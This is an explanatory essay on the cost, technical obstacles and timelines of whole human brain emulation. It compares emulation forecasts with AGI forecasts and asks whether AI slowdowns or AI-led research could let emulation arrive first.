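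The standard cost estimate for mapping a mouse brain comes from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Writers who cite the report give different figures. Zanichelli and colleagues cite it for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion". Schons, who worked on the same team, says in his essay for Asimov Press that the report put proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion, plus $200 million to $300 million for imaging. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives $10 billion for the whole project.

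The summary on Wellcome's site, *Scaling up connectomics*, says that proofreading a mouse connectome might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, but it does not estimate the price. That much work would cost $2 billion at $10 an hour, or $7 billion to $21 billion at $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. The two accounts may therefore describe the same amount of work at different wages.

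*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks down the higher estimate. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops a competing method, and says the numbers are adapted from Wellcome's report. They are $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years. The proofreading figures are inconsistent, because 7 to 15 years at that rate would cost $14 billion to $30 billion. Payne also says that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the total, but by his figures it is between 86 and 95 percent.

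Nobody could proofread a human brain this way, whichever price is right. If the work grows in proportion to brain volume, and a mouse brain takes 100,000 person-years, a human brain would take 240 million.

Software has already taken over some of the corrections. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program, trained for the male fly map, that suggests where to rejoin split neurons. By checking its best suggestions first, proofreaders could make 90 percent of the joins with 20 percent of the effort. The program also proposed about 200,000 joins for a million small fragments that nobody had looked at. These joins were reliable enough to accept without checking, but they raised the completeness of the map's connections by only 1.3 percentage points.

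The last tenth of the joins would therefore take four fifths of the effort, so it matters whether an emulation needs them. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, found that some overall measures of a network approach stable values as proofreading continues. A team can therefore estimate its progress and decide when to stop without knowing the correct map. This should save money in ordinary neuroscience. But these measures could settle while many individual connections are still wrong, and a copy of a particular person depends on those connections.

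### PATHFINDER

In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system that automates much of the proofreading. It first divides the images into high-confidence fragments, then proposes many ways of joining them into neurons. A second model uses a larger area to assess whether each proposed shape is plausible for a neuron. An axon that suddenly turned into a dendrite, for example, would be implausible. On a volume of mouse cortex, the developers report an error rate about a tenth that of earlier software, and up to 84 times as much proofreading per hour.

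Schons gives the resulting speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that is an hour of a proofreader's time, then a mouse brain would need

5 × 10^11 / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

or 3,700 person-years. This is 27 times less than Wellcome's 100,000, so the 84-fold improvement must be relative to a more pessimistic estimate. It would still be a huge advance, and would bring the cost of proofreading a mouse down to about $74 million at $10 an hour.

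At the same speed, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours of work, or nine million person-years. That would cost $180 billion and occupy 900,000 people for a decade. For 10,000 people to finish in a decade, the work would have to become about another 90 times faster. AI has improved quickly enough to make such a gain believable, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that PATHFINDER's result comes from high-quality images and still needs confirmation on other data. Missing sections and other imaging faults cause many of the errors that people have to correct, and a project that cut up 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue would have many such faults.

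### Barcodes

Another approach is to label the neurons so that the pieces identify themselves. In 2007, researchers introduced a method called Brainbow, which makes each neuron produce a random mixture of fluorescent proteins and so gives it one of about 100 colours. E11 Bio's version, PRISM, uses small protein tags that antibodies can detect. Each neuron makes a random selection of the tags. With 18 tags that are either present or absent, there are

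2^18 = 262,144

possible barcodes. Software can then match two pieces of an axon even if a section between them is missing, because they carry the same barcode.

Many neurons in a brain would share a barcode, but this matters only when the software might confuse them. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a human brain with 25 tags, which would give about 34 million barcodes, each shared by some 2,500 neurons. They estimate that about 10 million neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a cell they form a synapse with. Location and shape could distinguish many of these pairs.

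Getting the tags into the cells is harder. Viruses carry the necessary genes, and one of the better ones reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells after injection into the blood. Cells that receive the genes make different amounts of each protein, and the tags may spread unevenly within a cell, so the far end of an axon can seem to have a different barcode from the cell body. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, October 2025) reported that barcodes made the tracing of virus-labelled neurons more accurate in part of a mouse's hippocampus.

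Only living cells can make the barcode tags, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. The method couldn't be used on brains already preserved.

### A mouse brain for $100 million?

Schons claims that recent advances, namely expansion microscopy, E11's barcodes and PATHFINDER, could let researchers map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Asimov Press attributes the same figures to E11 Bio, and in December 2024 Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years at a hundredth of the earlier cost. The estimate therefore comes partly from people whose own method such a project would fund.

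LICONN would take about 370 microscope-years to image a mouse brain, so 93 microscopes could do it in four years. At $200,000 to $500,000 each, the microscopes would cost $19 million to $47 million. Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed would add $74 million, bringing the total to between $93 million and $121 million, excluding staff, antibodies and computing. Faster optics or working barcodes could reduce both the microscope and proofreading costs.

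Nobody has made the parts work together. PATHFINDER reached its speed on electron microscope images and may be slower on expanded tissue. The barcodes don't yet reach most neurons. Payne planned to increase the imaged volume about tenfold every year. Five years at that rate would multiply the volume by 100,000, but to reach a whole mouse brain it would have to start at 0.005 cubic millimetres, five times what LICONN imaged in 6.5 hours. He also expected to publish the first methods in early 2025, but they came out that October.

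Estimates of the cost of mapping a mouse brain have changed widely within a few years, which is another reason for caution. *What connectomics can learn from genomics* (Chen and Flint, 2021) describes a 2020 proposal to do it for hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023, Wellcome's report led people to expect billions, and now some expect $100 million. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves say that a comprehensive mouse programme would need between $100 million and $1 billion. The upper half of that range seems more likely for the first mouse, and five years seems short. Wellcome recommended a goal of 10 to 15 years, and in 2024 it funded a project at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge that aims to map complete vertebrate and mammalian brains (Wellcome, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*).

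Later mouse brains should cost less, because the microscopes and software would already exist. Payne suggests tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps as little as $10 million. Multiplying by 2,400 gives $24 billion for a human brain even at $10 million per mouse, and $240 billion at $100 million per mouse.

### Storing the images

Scanning a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution and two bytes per voxel would produce 2.4 zettabytes of images, about 15 percent of the world's digital storage in 2025. A one-year scan would generate 600 terabits per second. Zanichelli and colleagues compare this rate with that of the particle detectors at CERN, which produce about 8,000 terabits of raw data per second and discard most of it immediately.

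Compression makes the amount of data manageable. One method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold, and software can still trace the neurons afterwards. The compressed images of a whole human brain would take up 19 exabytes, which would cost about $4.5 billion a year to store at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. A project this large would probably build its own storage for less. Imaging in many colours, to read barcodes or proteins, multiplies the amount of data.

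The finished emulation needs only 3 to 5 petabytes, so projects could save storage by extracting the wiring as the images arrive and then deleting them. Payne expects mouse projects to process images as they come in, because storing one mouse's raw data in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Deleting the images is riskier with a human, because researchers who later find that they deleted something important can scan another mouse, but a person has only one brain. Even the 128-fold compression is a risk, since its developers tested whether the wiring could still be traced, not whether other details that might matter were kept.

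### Why not scan a living brain?

Every method that shows synapses in detail throughout a brain depends on treating dead tissue, so a person could not survive the scan. Electron microscopes need thin slices or a freshly cut surface, and expansion microscopy pulls the tissue apart. X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue and resolve details of about 30 nanometres, but the radiation needed for such sharp images can damage even a prepared sample.

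The methods that work in living brains either produce images that are too coarse or don't reach deep enough. The best MRI scans have voxels about a tenth of a millimetre across, and each would contain 125 billion of the 20-nanometre voxels needed to follow the thinnest axons. Light microscopes can resolve much finer detail, but brain tissue scatters light, so even the best reach only 1 to 1.3 millimetres below the surface.

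To scan a living brain in one day at 20 nanometres, a new kind of instrument would also have to record about 1.7 × 10^15 voxels per second, nearly nine million times the average rate of the best electron microscope. Spreading the scan over a year wouldn't solve the problem, because a living brain's synapses change over days and weeks. The first regions scanned would be out of date before the last ones were finished.

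## Is a human emulation likely before AGI?

A human emulation probably won't come before AGI. Schons, who led the work on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, thinks one could run by the late 2040s if nothing major goes wrong. As of July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Emulation has a good chance of coming first only if AGI arrives decades later than that, as some experts still expect.

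### Sandberg's random futures

The most explicit forecast of emulation comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. Sandberg assumes that emulation needs affordable hardware, a way to scan a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. It therefore arrives with the last of the three:

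T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

To find T_hardware, he draws a level of detail (centred near level 5, which includes ion channels), a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for how computing power per dollar will grow. T_hardware is the first year the budget buys enough computing power. For the other two dates, he draws the year research on industrial-scale scanning begins, which falls within three decades of 2014. He then adds about ten years for scanning, give or take ten, and a much more variable period for neuroscience.

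Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those that ended in an emulation, the median date was 2064, and half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040.

The level of detail an emulation needs can change its arrival date by decades. Moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing needed by about 10^7, or 23 doublings. If the price of computing halves every two to two and a half years, that adds 47 to 58 years to the wait for hardware. Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion shortens the wait by only 20 to 25 years. Neither change affects the date if hardware is ready before the neuroscience and scanning, but hardware arrived last in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

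The choice of growth curve for computing matters as much as the level of detail in the emulation. Sandberg's main version uses curves that eventually flatten, and in 20 percent of its scenarios computing never becomes cheap enough. With an older set of price data, the median date moves to 2059, but computing never becomes cheap enough in 51 percent of scenarios. With a curve that rises more slowly but never flattens, the median date is 2115.

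Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses, and two of them now look optimistic. He left out memory because he expected it to be affordable years before processing power, but memory now largely determines how many chips an emulation needs. Twelve of the 30 possible starting years have also passed, arguably without the shift to industrial scanning he had in mind. The remaining starting years average 2035, compared with 2029 for the full range.

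### Schons's path from fly to human

In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or zebrafish larva in three to eight years. If they succeed, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

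Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, budgets about $100 million for the small animal. Recording 50 whole brains would take three years and cost $25 million, and mapping the same brains would cost $50 million. Most of the rest would pay for a virtual body, experiments on neuromodulation and a reserve. He expects learning and neuromodulation to need further experiments but does not estimate their cost.

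For a mouse, he wants two more advances first. Software has to trace neurons without human proofreaders, which he thinks will take three to five years. Researchers also have to find out whether a program can predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which he thinks will take two to ten years. He considers the second step speculative, but it would be hard to skip, because on current trends nobody will record the activity of a whole mouse brain for decades.

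The step from mouse to human is mainly a matter of scale. A human brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons, so costs would have to halve about ten times for a human project to cost what a mouse project did. At one halving every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, that would take 20 years. If costs fell as quickly as those of DNA sequencing, it could take less than ten. Schons's optimistic dates put the human about 13 years after the mouse. Those dates already depend on cheaper methods, since he expects that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

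Muir, writing for the Allen Institute in May 2026, reports that human emulation is "likely a few decades away". The article is about Schons's project and quotes one of his co-authors, so this is not a separate forecast. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) draws on other people, and its 173 forecasters had a median of November 2073 in October 2025. The question may not resolve until 2300, so most of them have little reason to expect anyone to score their answers.

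### Whose brain, and can it learn?

These forecasts do not all describe the same achievement. Sandberg's is for a one-to-one model of a scanned brain, which would be a copy of a particular person. He does not separately estimate the time needed to discover the rules of learning, so that time is part of his highly uncertain allowance for neuroscience.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. His essay for Asimov Press calls copying a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder". His definition of an emulation includes plasticity, so in principle his late-2040s brain could learn. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes expert forecasts as generally being about simulating a brain for a few seconds, which would only require a frozen emulation. That is narrower than Schons's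 definition, though it may be close to what his budget would buy, because he could not estimate the cost of the experiments on learning. So his date is best read as an optimistic estimate for a generic brain that may or may not learn. A copy of a particular person that can keep learning would presumably come later.

### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group bases this forecast mainly on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August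 2026, the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

An automated coder is not yet AGI. The group gives later dates for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for a "weakly general" AI system, which has to pass a fairly easy set of tests, was August 2028. The median for a harder version, whose tests include assembling a model car, was October 2032. At the current pace, the first complete map of a mouse brain might not exist by then. Schons notes that the US National Institutes of Health has a programme to build the infrastructure for such a map by 2033.

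The slowest of these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

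| Forecast | What has to exist | Median or central date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Emulation of a particular brain | 2064, if it ever arrives | Random scenarios based on his guesses |
| Schons, 2025 and 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s if all goes well, otherwise 20 to 50 years later | Costs, trends and expert interviews |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Full emulation of a human brain | November 2073 | 173 forecasters |
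| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Trend in coding ability, plus judgement |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that passes a set of tests | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than leading professionals at all non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | Survey of experts |

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions of AGI. An AI could replace most programmers years before it outperformed the best judges, therapists and salespeople. The experts may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

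The relevant definition of AGI depends on what the emulation is for. Someone who wants digital workers has to worry about AI that can do most office jobs, which could arrive well before AGI as the institute defines it. If emulations are meant to make AI safer, the concern is the first dangerous AI, which might be excellent at programming but mediocre at much else.

### An illustration of the odds

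A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the AGI forecast. It is an illustration, with assumptions chosen partly for convenience. Count the years from 2026, and suppose that the waits for emulation and for AGI each follow a lognormal distribution. This is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so it allows very long delays but no dates in the past. If the median waits are m_E and m_A, the spreads are s_E and s_A, and the waits are independent, the chance that emulation comes first is

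P = Φ( ln(m_A / m_E) / √(s_E² + s_A²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

A median wait of 38 years and a spread of 0.51 closely match Sandberg's results, including the small chance of emulation before 2040. For early AGI, the estimate uses the Metaculus median of six years and assumes a one in four chance that it takes less than three years and the same chance that it takes more than twelve, which gives a spread of 1.03.

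For late AGI, the expert panel's answers imply a 40 percent chance by 2050 and an 80 percent chance by 2100. A lognormal curve through those two points has the same spread and a median wait of 31 years, which puts the median arrival date in 2057. The median is later than 2050 because it includes the chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

| Median date for emulation | Chance emulation is first, AGI median 2032 | Chance emulation is first, AGI median 2057 |
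|---|---|---|
| 2048 (Schons's optimistic date) | 13% | 62% |
| 2064 (Sandberg) | 5% | 43% |
| 2083 (middle of Schons's slower range) | 3% | 30% |

All six figures assume that emulation is possible. With a one in five chance that it never arrives, as in Sandberg's main version, the 43 percent would fall to 34 percent.

Forecasters are more pessimistic than this. On Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1 percent chance. Some of the difference may come from the assumed spread of AGI dates. Even in the early case, it leaves a one in five chance that AGI arrives after 2040, and nearly all of emulation's chances in that column depend on such delays.

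### Why the two dates are linked

The formula also wrongly treats the two waits as independent. Better AI helps researchers trace neurons and fit models to recordings, and cheaper chips help both fields. If AGI is late because AI progress has stalled or chips have stopped getting cheaper, emulation will probably be late too. A correlation of 0.5 between the two waits (on the logarithmic scale) would lower Sandberg's 5 percent to 2 percent, and his 43 percent to 41 percent. The early case changes more because emulation can come first there only if AGI is unusually late, and then emulation is likely to be late too. A deliberate slowdown of AI would raise the chance that emulation comes first, because it could delay AGI without delaying emulation.

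Progress towards emulation could also bring AGI closer, since Byrnes expects the work of understanding the brain to produce brain-like AGI first. He writes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that emulation still wouldn't come first even if researchers had already stored complete human connectomes by then. But he thinks the two might arrive at nearly the same time, and that with secrecy and luck there might be a few years in which only emulations existed.

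*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Researchers will probably be able to emulate parts or aspects of a human brain long before a whole one. A partial emulation might not speak or think, but it could still reproduce some of what makes human brains so capable, and AI developers could use it. A forecaster who hears of a breakthrough in emulation should therefore expect both human emulation and AGI sooner, perhaps by similar amounts.

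This argument is weaker for AI systems like today's, which were developed with little use of detailed brain maps. If developers reach AGI in the early 2030s by scaling up and improving current methods, emulation research will probably have had little effect on when they reached it.

### The size of the field

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that everyone who focuses specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after more than a decade. By comparison, the Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists, and CERN has about 2,500 staff and works with more than 12,000 scientists elsewhere.

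The same summary estimates that the world spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years, mostly through small academic grants. Only some of that research helps emulation. A rough estimate of spending on emulation itself is a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. At about $2 billion a day, the four companies would spend as much every six hours as basic neuroscience receives in a year.

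### What money on AI's scale could change

If a human project costs 1,000 times as much as a mouse project, a sponsor with that much money could pay the difference instead of waiting for the ten price halvings that Schons's argument allows for. A $100 billion connectome would cost less than two months of the four companies' capital spending. The sponsor could also buy thousands of microscopes at once and record many animals in parallel.

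The research on predicting a neuron's activity from its structure would benefit too. Schons suggests recording from two cubic millimetres of brain in each animal for about ten hours, then mapping the same tissue. One of the two cubes would come from a fixed list of regions, so that researchers could compare animals, and the other from a different part of the brain each time. He does not know whether a working model would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cubic-millimetre-hours of recordings. If each cube costs $0.5 million to $5 million, then even 10,000 would cost

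(10,000 / 10) × ($0.5 million to $5 million) = $0.5 billion to $5 billion

This equals one to ten years of the world's spending on basic neuroscience, but less than three days of the technology companies' capital spending. But money alone would not guarantee the result. Schons wants at least 200 images a second from each cube, and nobody can yet record a cubic millimetre of mouse brain that fast with single-cell resolution. The structure might also not contain enough information.

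Other steps have to happen in sequence, however much a sponsor spends. Researchers need to learn from small animals which molecules matter before they can decide what to label in a mouse, and they should have a working mouse emulation before they destroy a human brain to copy it. To test whether an emulation learns as a real animal does over six months, they have to observe a real animal for six months. Chemical preparation takes a minimum amount of time, and Schons points out that some hands-on skills take years or decades to acquire. If a sponsor quickly hired 10,000 people, few would already know how to do the work.

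As a rough guess, an unlimited programme that began in 2027 would run the first human emulation between 2035 and 2047. Work on small animals, automatic tracing and structure could proceed at the same time and would take three to ten years on Schons's estimates. Building and testing a mouse emulation would take another two to five years. Scanning and tracing a human brain, then fitting and testing the model, would take three to five more, for a total of 8 to 20 years.

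That would be much earlier than Sandberg's median, but still later than the Metaculus date for AGI. With a median of 2041 for emulation, the formula gives emulation a 21 percent chance of coming first if the AGI median is 2032, as on Metaculus, and a 74 percent chance if it is 2057, as in the expert panel. Funding emulation on the scale of AI could therefore plausibly make it arrive before AGI if the expert panel is right, but probably not if the Metaculus forecasters are.

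Nobody has proposed spending that much soon. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists possible projects and places an international effort of $10 billion or more on human emulation "about a decade or more" from now. Waiting is sensible if researchers do not yet know what such a project should measure. Emulation also offers investors less than AI does before the work is finished. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, but few customers would buy a partial emulation of a mouse brain. Schons thinks the first emulations with economic value might be of honeybees, which pollinate crops, and mosquitoes, which spread malaria. The customers most likely to pay for partial emulations of human brains may be AI developers looking for better algorithms, and their money would also help AGI arrive sooner.

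## Would slower AI, or research done by AI, change the timing?

Supporters of emulation have two main replies to the objection that AGI will come first. Governments and companies could slow AI down until emulation catches up, or advanced AI could do the remaining research quickly. The replies conflict, because a slowdown would delay the advanced AI needed for the research.

### How long a delay emulation would need

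AI companies have begun to discuss short delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if it gave "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. He wants to use that time to make AI models safer, not to build emulations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposes laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

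The delays so far have lasted weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. Even the 2023 open letter calling for a pause asked for only six months or more, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Metaculus's date for AGI (2032) and Schons's optimistic date for emulation (2048) are 16 years apart, or about 140 six-week delays.

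The table below shows how much delaying AGI would improve emulation's chances of coming first. It uses the same lognormal curves as the earlier illustration, with an AGI median of 2032, and adds a fixed delay to every possible AGI date. It assumes emulation research continues at its normal speed.

| Delay to AGI | Crash programme (median 2041) | Schons's optimistic date (2048) | Sandberg's median (2064) |
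|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 13% | 5% |
| 2 years | 26% | 15% | 6% |
| 10 years | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| 20 years | 87% | 66% | 30% |

A two-year pause in AI would hardly matter. A ten-year pause would make emulation more likely than AI to arrive first only if someone also funded emulation on the scale of AI, and if Sandberg is right, even 20 years would probably be too short. A slowdown would have to be just as drastic. Stretching a six-year wait for AI to 22 years would mean holding progress to a little over a quarter of its expected speed until 2048.

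A limit on computing power alone might not achieve this. Suppose that the computing used to train the largest models grows 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. Together they multiply AI's effective computing power by 13.5 a year. If governments froze the size of training runs and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, each year of progress would take

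ln 13.5 / ln 3 ≈ 2.4 years

and the six-year wait would become about 14 years, which still ends before 2048. Algorithms might improve more slowly without larger experiments, so the freeze could buy more time than this. But a moratorium meant to last for decades would probably have to restrict research on algorithms too, and people can do some of that research with small models on ordinary computers. Byrnes considers a worldwide halt to such research extremely unlikely.

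The moratorium would also need exceptions for emulation. Researchers use AI to trace neurons, and a human emulation might need 40,000 to 60,000 H100s, enough to train a powerful AI model. Inspectors would have to check that the chips were simulating a brain. If the emulations were supposed to solve a safety problem, the moratorium would have to continue while they worked on it, and on current hardware they would run at no more than about five times human speed.

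### What advanced AI could not hurry

Computers have already taken over much of the work of mapping brains. When the biologist Gerry Rubin joined the laboratory that mapped the worm, as a graduate student in 1971, his colleagues had bought a giant computer to trace its neurons. After about two years they realised it was far too weak, and they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* says that the reconstruction of the male fly's brain depended almost entirely on AI. This is an exaggeration, since experts still had to proofread the map, but better AI could presumably do that too. People still had to dissect the fly, slice its brain and image the slices.

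A memo on AI-safety strategy, posted on an online forum, estimates that even if superintelligent AI did all the thinking, a human emulation would take about six months at best, and more plausibly over a year, because several physical steps would remain slow.

Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. A superintelligent AI could choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but if the first batch of cells revealed an unexpected process, the AI would have to wait for another batch to mature.

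The chemistry also takes time. The steps listed in the memo add up to about 34 hours per cubic-millimetre block of brain before imaging, mostly spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in. Laboratories could treat many blocks at once, so this step might take only several weeks for a whole brain. However, the memo allows 6.5 hours to image each block, which is how long LICONN took to image a thousandth of that volume. Even with the faster optics that researchers hope for, imaging would take about five days per block (16,000 microscope-years spread over 1.2 million blocks).

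A faster scan needs more microscopes. Finishing in two months would take 96,000, and manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. At current prices, 96,000 would cost $17 billion to $24 billion. The memo's best case assumes around $10 billion for all equipment, which is enough only if new factories could build the microscopes for little more than the cost of their parts.

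The builders would also need to test the method on mice first. The memo suggests two months as an optimistic estimate for one round of building and testing, but a test of learning over six months would still take six months.

A six-month project might spend two months on neurons, two on a mouse and two on the human. Everything would have to work the first time, and factories would have to start building microscopes before anyone knew which molecules they needed to detect. Nobody would have time to test whether the emulation's memories lasted more than a few weeks. If the project instead needed two three-month batches of neurons, three two-month rounds with mice, a six-month learning test and a one-year human scan, it would take 30 months, without any tests on monkeys or time to fit and check the human model. The memo's "more than a year" is reasonable as a minimum, but two to three years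 seems more likely.

AI might avoid waiting for neurons to mature by simulating their molecules. Bartol and colleagues (2025) simulated about 1,000 molecules of one signalling system in a single dendritic spine, and ten seconds of biological time took roughly 2,400 processor-core hours. Learning depends on many more molecules and on processes that take minutes or hours. According to the memo, a useful simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a measurement on a living cell. The simulation would yield more information, because researchers could see every molecule at every moment instead of only the final state. A superintelligent AI might also find much cheaper ways to run simulations, but it could do little to make neurons mature faster.

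### Emulation after AGI

If AI does the research, the timing objection was right that AGI would come first. Someone who wants an emulation to survive could benefit, since AI might build one decades sooner than people would. But emulations meant to make AGI safe would arrive after AGI. People would also have to trust AI to design the chemistry, derive the learning rules and write the model, possibly without being able to check its work. If they could trust an AI that much, they would have less need for emulated humans to supervise it.

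Emulation would benefit more from a moratorium that began after AI could do most scientific research but before it became too dangerous to control. Governments would stop AI from improving and use the existing systems to build emulations. A pause of two or three years might then be enough, which is much closer to the delay Amodei wants. This would work only if AI could run the project before it became too dangerous to use, and if governments recognised the right moment and agreed to stop.

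### Whether funding emulation now would help

The memo uses a similar scenario to estimate how much early funding would help. Suppose a moratorium begins when AI can build emulations, and building one takes T months. In any short period, the moratorium collapses with a probability of h per month, so it survives for t months with probability e^(−ht). If funding emulation research today would save D months later, the emulation arrives after T − D months instead of T. The chance that it arrives before the collapse rises by

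e^(−h(T − D)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hD × e^(−hT)

The approximation holds when hD is small. For a fixed D, the gain is greatest when h = 1/T, so that the moratorium lasts as long on average as the emulation takes to build. The gain is then about D/(eT), where e is about 2.718. In the memo's example, $100 million of funding saves 0.3 months and building takes 12, so the most it can add is

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

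If the moratorium lasted five years on average, the gain would fall to about 0.4 percent, because the emulation would probably have arrived in time without the funding. If it lasted two months on average, the gain would be only 0.04 percent, because the moratorium would almost certainly collapse before the emulation was ready, with or without the funding.

The result depends most on D. The memo's guess is that if AGI is five years away, all the field's work before then will save only one month, because advanced AI will soon improve on most of it. The memo attributes 30 percent of that month to $100 million of funding. If the field's work saved six months, the same funding would account for 1.8 months, and the gain could be about 6 percent.

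That larger figure is plausible if the money goes to slow experiments. Advanced AI could rewrite a tracing program in an afternoon, but it could not quickly repeat a study that followed mice for two years. Researchers could record how animals learn over months, preserve their brains, and leave the scanning and tracing for later.

The formula also assumes that the risk of collapse stays constant. But a moratorium might expire on an agreed date, or weaken gradually as smaller groups learned to build powerful AI with cheaper chips. Arriving a week earlier could then be decisive or have no effect, depending on the timing.

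To turn the gain into a reduction in catastrophic risk, the memo's author lowers it to 0.3 percent, since h is unlikely to have its ideal value. He then assumes a 1 percent chance that such a moratorium happens and emulations are useful in it, and a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

By this estimate, $100 million would lower the risk by three in a million. All three numbers are guesses, and if each were three times higher, the result would be 27 times higher.

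### Whether emulation research would speed up AGI

Funding emulation research could also do harm if AI developers use partial emulations long before anyone can emulate a whole person. A critic of the field suggests on an online forum that developers could, for example, enlarge the cortex of an emulated mouse many times and train it for tasks that no mouse performs. In this critic's view, emulation research is harmful until it is almost finished, and it will probably stall or take a long time before then.

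The critic also thinks the usual shortcuts would make this worse. If researchers don't know how some part of a neuron works, they can train a network to fill the gap. But it is easier to train a network that works than one that works as a human does, so each gap filled this way could make the model more capable without making it more human. A researcher might avoid the brain's learning rules and build a frozen emulation, but that would be about as useful as the language models that already exist. A secret project might keep its discoveries from AI developers, but it would have to employ many specialists for years without a leak.

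Supporters reply that AI companies are advancing quickly without such help. They also point out that researchers can read every number inside a language model and still cannot explain how it works, so a complete record of a brain might not reveal the brain's algorithm either. The critic answers that developers can train and enlarge a system without understanding it. He adds that if AI companies already had everything they needed, emulations would have no special ability to contribute.

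This disagreement depends on whether brains can do something important that AI will still lack. If they can, emulations might be valuable even alongside advanced AI, but AI developers could get that ability first from partial emulations. If they can't, emulation research is less dangerous, but we also have less reason to want emulations as workers or researchers. The argument is weak against emulation meant to preserve a particular person, because AI developers have no use for that person's childhood memories.

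Some investors are betting that studying the brain can improve AI. The start-up Flourish raised $500 million to develop brain-inspired AI that uses less power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Chowdhry reports in *Flourish* that the company wants to find the brain's "core algorithm". Zanichelli's team estimates that the world spends about as much on basic neuroscience in a year as Flourish raised. At least one well-funded company would therefore be looking for any useful discovery about the cortex that emulation researchers published.

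### Byrnes's defence of connectomics

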